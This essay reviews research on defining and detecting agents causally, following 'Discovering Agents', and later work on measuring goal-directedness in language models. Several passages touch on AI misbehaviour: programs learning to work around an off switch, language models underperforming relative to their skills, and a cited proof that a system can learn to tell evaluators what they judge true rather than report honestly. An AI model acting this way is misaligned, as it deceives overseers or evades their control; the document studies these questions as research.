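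Roman Leventov, who wrote a long critique of the paper, also arrived at a single agent when he started from the one-step actor-critic algorithm in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. He kept the action as a decision and treated the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind it. This seems a natural way to describe the program, since the critic affects the world only through the actor. Leventov's description differs from the diagram Christiano had questioned, where the critic makes the decision and the actor's choice is treated as a chance variable.

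Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the missing derivation in 2026, using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. To apply it, one specifies which detailed variables correspond to which simple ones, and how to translate each intervention. The simple model is valid if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome always gives the same distribution of results as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. Their stronger version of the condition also requires every intervention in the simple model to correspond to one in the detailed model.

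Translating between the two models of the actor-critic program is easy because A, S and R are the same in both. The proof then compares the models under every possible setting of the state and reward mechanisms. In the detailed model, the critic computes the expected reward of each action and the actor takes the action with the higher value. In the simple model, the agent takes the action with the higher expected reward. The action is always the same in both models, so the simple one is a valid abstraction. Its agent also maximizes expected reward under every setting, which justifies making the reward its utility.

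The proof relies on the critic being accurate about every action. The critic's utility alone doesn't guarantee this, because W scores only the prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic correctly values waiting at 0.26 but wrongly values pushing at 0.1, and the actor always waits. The actor can't get a higher prediction by pushing, and the critic can't improve its score by changing its estimate for an action the actor never takes. The program therefore earns 0.26 when it could earn 0.66. Real programs try different actions during training partly to escape this problem. The single-agent diagram is right for a program that has explored enough, but may be wrong before then.

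The number of agents in the system therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* allows for this by limiting the discovery of agents to cases with "a given set of variables" and certain assumptions.

### Groups that act as one

The same theory can be applied to larger groups, but it first needs a way to exclude trivial agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call something an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. Without a further condition, everything would qualify, because any behaviour is optimal when utility is constant. A rock that blocks a pipe would count as an agent indifferent to every outcome. This description would fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

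They then tested how well they could predict a country's behaviour by treating it as a single agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The simulated interventions, which could stand for taxes or advocacy, reduce how much individual citizens gain from pollution. A neural network learned to translate these changes into changes in a country's preferences, which they used to predict how much each country would pollute. They compared the prediction errors on 500 new interventions with those of a baseline that assumes the intervention has no effect.

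| Voting method | How it works | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

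The median result is the most informative because the model predicted well even though an exact match wasn't guaranteed. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the citizens' utilities add up to exactly the kind of utility function that the model uses for a country, so the researchers knew beforehand that an exact match existed. The failure under random dictatorship is harder to interpret because the outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, and no model given only the intervention can predict the draw. Some of the error would therefore remain even if each country had perfectly stable preferences on average.

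This is a numerical test of collective agency in simulated countries, with votes computed from equations. Nobody ran the algorithms in *Discovering Agents* on these countries, so the result doesn't test those algorithms.

### Decisions that somebody can override

A smaller correction concerns a 2021 model by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, in which a human can override a program's actions. Their influence diagram showed the program's policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow from the override to the policy. Arrows into a decision represent what the decision-maker observes, so a reader could conclude that the program knows about each override before it acts.

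Kenton and colleagues moved the policy to the level of mechanisms. In their version, the program's decision D leads to X, the action that happens, which may be the human's choice instead. An arrow from X̃ to D̃ shows that the program's rule depends on how overriding works in general. For example, a delivery robot might learn that people usually stop it near the stairs and plan a different route, without knowing whether anyone will stop it today. The correction separates what a program has learned from what it can see, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a program will work around its off switch. It doesn't overturn any result about how such programs behave.

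### Two cases the algorithms get wrong

Kenton and colleagues also report two systems for which Algorithm 2 gives the wrong diagram. Both break Assumption 1, which says that each agent has its own utility and can affect it through its decisions. They believe that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph in both cases and that Algorithm 2 mistranslates it.

The assistance game models how a robot might help a person. The person knows their own preferences, but the robot must infer them by watching. Each makes two decisions, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it gives all four decisions the same colour and reports a single agent.

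This loses the point of the assistance game, which is that the robot is uncertain about something the human knows. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two might be separated by a condition called sufficient recall, which requires that a single agent's decision rules not depend on each other in a circle. A circle among the rules of a supposed single agent would be a sign that more than one agent was involved. They leave this to future work.

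A human and a robot with the same goal aren't necessarily a single agent, because whether a team counts as one agent also depends on how its members reason about each other. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They each receive 2 if both choose 1, but only 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. Treating them as one agent would therefore lead to a wrong prediction, unless each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice, in which case both would choose 1.

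In the other failure, the algorithms miss one of two agents. The first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects the first agent's utility. Suppose a householder can mark valuables so that the police can trace them. The marks don't stop a theft or bring anything back, but they make the thief more likely to be caught. Marking the valuables does nothing for the householder on any given night, but burglars may go elsewhere if they learn that this householder marks everything.

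Algorithm 1 holds the burglar's rule fixed, so the householder's choice can't change the householder's losses, and the householder has no reason to respond to anything. No terminal edge therefore points to the householder's rule, so Algorithm 2 labels both the choice and the losses as chance variables. The mechanised graph contains the route by which marking benefits the householder, from the householder's rule to the burglar's rule, then to the burglar's decision and the householder's losses. But Assumptions 2 and 3, which describe how agents choose their rules, exclude agents that plan along this route.

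Threats, promises and reputations work this way, because they benefit an agent by changing what others decide to do. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their own decision rules like this, and how to change Algorithm 2 to find those agents.

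## Can the method be used on real systems, and what has later work changed?

Outside worked examples like these, anyone using the method would have to decide what to measure and pay for the experiments, and the result would be only a yes-or-no answer. Critics have objected to all three, and some of the later work, much of it by the same researchers, is relevant to their objections.

### Which variables are mechanisms?

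Carey commented under Kenton and colleagues' forum post that finding an agent is easy once a modeller has separated object-level variables from mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with this separation already made. Leventov made a similar complaint and pointed to an apparent inconsistency. Kenton and colleagues moved the policy in Langlois and Everitt's diagram to the level of mechanisms, but left the recommender's model of its user among the object-level variables, though it also looks like a mechanism.

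Everitt agreed that the method relies on the split between object-level variables and mechanisms, and replied that the appendix on the bandit algorithm shows where the split comes from. When a situation repeats, object-level variables take a new value in each round, as the option picked and the reward do, and mechanisms are whatever determines how those values arise across rounds.

This works for the bandit and the mouse, but somebody has to decide how long a round is, and the result can depend on that choice. For example, if a language model changes its strategy partway through a game, the strategy is a mechanism when each move counts as a round but not when the whole game does. The ambiguity about models with fixed weights therefore returns. Leventov raised a related worry, that people can change their policy because of a single event. A one-time decision, such as whether to merge two companies,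 has no rounds.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the labels matter with an example of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on before it moves. The cheese's position affects both what the mouse does and whether it succeeds, much as Ũ did for the mouse on ice. The algorithms find an agent if the modeller draws this system with mechanism variables, but not if the modeller leaves them out.

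Kenton and colleagues could answer that the second drawing is incomplete, because their definition gives every object-level variable a mechanism. If the experimenter added the missing mechanisms and rewarded the mouse for walking away from the cheese, the mouse would learn a new rule and the algorithms would find it. This seems a fair reply for a mouse that can learn, but it doesn't help with a system that nobody can retrain or whose mechanisms nobody knows how to change.

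### Which variables belong in the model?

The labels also depend on what the modeller leaves out. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer gets built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If people measured temperature on a different scale, a designer who knew this would draw a different blueprint. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is therefore the decision and a correct reading is the utility. Two other modellers each leave out one variable and get different labels.

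| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means something different when the model omits the blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how a blueprint becomes a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the temperature scale. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometers get built, and that does depend on the scale. In general, if a model omits the true utility, the variables that directly cause it are labelled as utilities instead. If it omits the true decision, the variables that the decision directly affects are labelled as decisions.

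Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a choice of variables. They advise modellers to pick variables that they care about and know how to measure and change, and to avoid pairs in which a value of one variable can rule out a value of the other by definition. In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that merging variables would not affect whether a system contains any agent, but had no results to support this. The paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether agents are discovered. Leaving out variables certainly can affect this. If a model includes the mouse's choice but nothing that the choice affects, there can be no terminal edge, so the procedure will not identify the mouse as an agent.

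In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this to agency in general. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts in pursuit of it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For the condition about the source of actions, they rely on Kenton and colleagues and claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. The thermometer example doesn't show this, since all three modellers find an agent and disagree only about the labels.

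Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that agency depends on a frame of reference, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to future work. Even if they are right, agency could still be worth measuring. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame agree on the speed. Physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, but nobody has equivalent rules for agency except in special cases, such as the abstraction result for the actor and critic.

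### What would the experiments cost?

A reader of the forum post asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton had not considered this in detail, but thought that with N variables the running time would grow as N², which is roughly the number of pairs to test. For each pair, however, the published procedure also goes through every combination of values of the other variables, because one variable might affect another only when the rest of the system is in a particular state. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

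The difference is already large for the mouse. D, X and U have two values each, which gives 8 combinations. If the mechanisms can only be deterministic rules, which is all Assumption 5 requires, D̃ has two settings, "always left" and "always right". X̃ and Ũ have four each, because there are four ways to turn a two-valued input into a two-valued output. The whole system has 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 joint settings.

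To test every possible arrow into one variable, the experimenter has to try every combination of the other variables' settings. That takes 128 experiments for a variable with two settings and 64 for a variable with four, or 640 for the whole system, which has only 30 ordered pairs of variables. Each experiment needs enough runs to estimate a distribution, and the mouse needs time to relearn whenever a mechanism changes. Larger systems are impractical without shortcuts. If a yes-or-no variable has five yes-or-no causes, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible deterministic rules for how it depends on them.

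An experimenter can stop testing a pair as soon as one comparison reveals an arrow, but has to make every comparison to rule one out. This matters for identifying a terminal edge, because the experimenter has to show that the mouse's rule never responds to the cheese once the mouse's choice has no effects. Kenton and colleagues mention in a footnote that faster algorithms exist but usually need stronger assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, though this could change the labels and the number of agents.

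Everitt thought it hardly mattered how demanding the experiment was, because the main value of the work was to clarify concepts such as influence and incentives. Another reader objected that the paper discusses empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded having put the point slightly too strongly, and wrote that it is important that somebody could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when nobody can run it in practice.

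The actor-critic example supports Everitt, because asking how each part would respond to a change in the environment was enough to show what was wrong with Christiano's diagram, without collecting any data. That worked because the actor and critic follow simple rules that we can reason about. We often can't predict how a large neural network would respond to a change that nobody has tried, and in those cases we can't rely on an imagined experiment.

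The claims have become more modest over time. Unlike the 2022 version, the journal abstract includes a qualification about a given set of variables and certain assumptions. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues, including Everitt, called the algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice".

### Agents by degrees

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that they could compute, and that gives a score instead of a yes or no. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. Each of these behaviours is a model, m, of what the system might do. For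 one decision with n options, the score is:

MEG = max over m of E[log m(action | observation) − log(1/n)]

E is the average over what the system actually does, and log(1/n) is the score of a random guess. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees the cheese and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model assigns the same probabilities, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because reliable failure is as unlikely to be an accident as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues note that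 such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 when 10 per cent of its moves were random to almost zero when 90 per cent were. A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. When a neural network searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and the network could pick out that narrower goal.

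MEG needs no mechanism variables, which avoids Carey's objection. But without interventions, it measures only how a system behaves in the situations it normally encounters, so a fixed script that happens to lead to the cheese can get a high score, as it can under Orseau and colleagues' test. MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of MEG and suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix it.

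MEG also can't always tell a goal from a means to it. If a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variable, the system provably scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. The mouse on ice would therefore score at least as high for its position as for the cheese, the confusion that terminal edges were meant to prevent.

The choice of variables matters for MEG too. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we measure it against its own actions, so we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

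Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, the mouse's world contains no cheese, so no behaviour is better than random wandering at getting cheese, and they argue that every behaviour is then equally goal-directed. But MEG scores every behaviour zero in that case, which seems right.

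Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is better. A mouse that walks to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Interventions such as swapping the cheese for bread can separate some of these possibilities, but only if the experimenter thinks of them. *Discovering Agents* has the same problem, because it can only find goals that are among the variables in the model.

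They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, though they admit that this may be due to the type of classifier they used. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both tests a language model agent in altered environments and probes its internal activations for information about the goal. The agent coped with alterations that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

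A system might also do badly on a task because it lacks ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They asked eight language models to stack blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They first tested each model's skills separately, then used the results to simulate how well it would do if it used those skills fully. A model's score is the fraction of the gap between random performance and that level that it closes. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's skills would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

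Most models did not make a full effort, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but it measures something different from agency as Kenton and colleagues define it. A model could use its full ability on the block tasks and still fail to adapt if the effects of its actions changed. And a model that seems to use less than its full ability may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

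### Assuming that agents adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024) start from the idea that agents adapt, citing *Discovering Agents*. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that if an agent chooses the best policy after each of a large set of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its utility. The result covers almost all decision problems of the kind they study, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

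Suppose, for example, that a forecaster earns a point for correctly predicting rain or no rain, and normally predicts rain. We tell the forecaster that we will force the day to be dry with probability r, and we gradually raise r. If the true chance of rain is 0.8, the chance after our intervention is 0.8 × (1 − r), which falls below one half when r passes 0.375. The forecaster then does better by predicting no rain, so we can work out the true chance of rain from the value of r at which it switches. We can also learn what causes the rain by intervening on other variables, such as air pressure, and seeing whether the switching point moves. Richens and Everitt thus use a known agent's responses to learn about its environment, whereas Kenton and colleagues change an environment to find out whether it contains an agent.

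They also show that an agent whose choices are nearly optimal must have an approximately correct model, and that the model's error must shrink as the choices improve. This partly answers Carey's question about how accurate an ant's beliefs must be before it counts as an agent. The better the ant copes with a wide range of changes, the more accurate its model has to be, but there is no threshold of accuracy at which it becomes an agent.

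However, the theorem covers only decisions that don't change the parts of the environment that affect the utility, such as predictions and diagnoses. It doesn't apply to the mouse on ice, which gets its cheese by moving. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. They tested their method only on simulated environments with two hidden variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also finds that an agent looking only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

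*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes adaptation by defining an agent as a map from any intervention on the environment to a policy. Its example is a program that answers questions about the weather using reports from a weather station. If the program learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", a capable agent will estimate the wind from the other readings instead.

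They use this definition to study whether developers can train a system to report its beliefs honestly. They prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee this, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true, and it can behave identically to an honest system until the evaluators are wrong.

Under this definition, a map that returns the same policy for every intervention is also an agent, though not a capable one, so the rock in the pipe would qualify. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, so they don't need a definition that distinguishes agents from non-agents.
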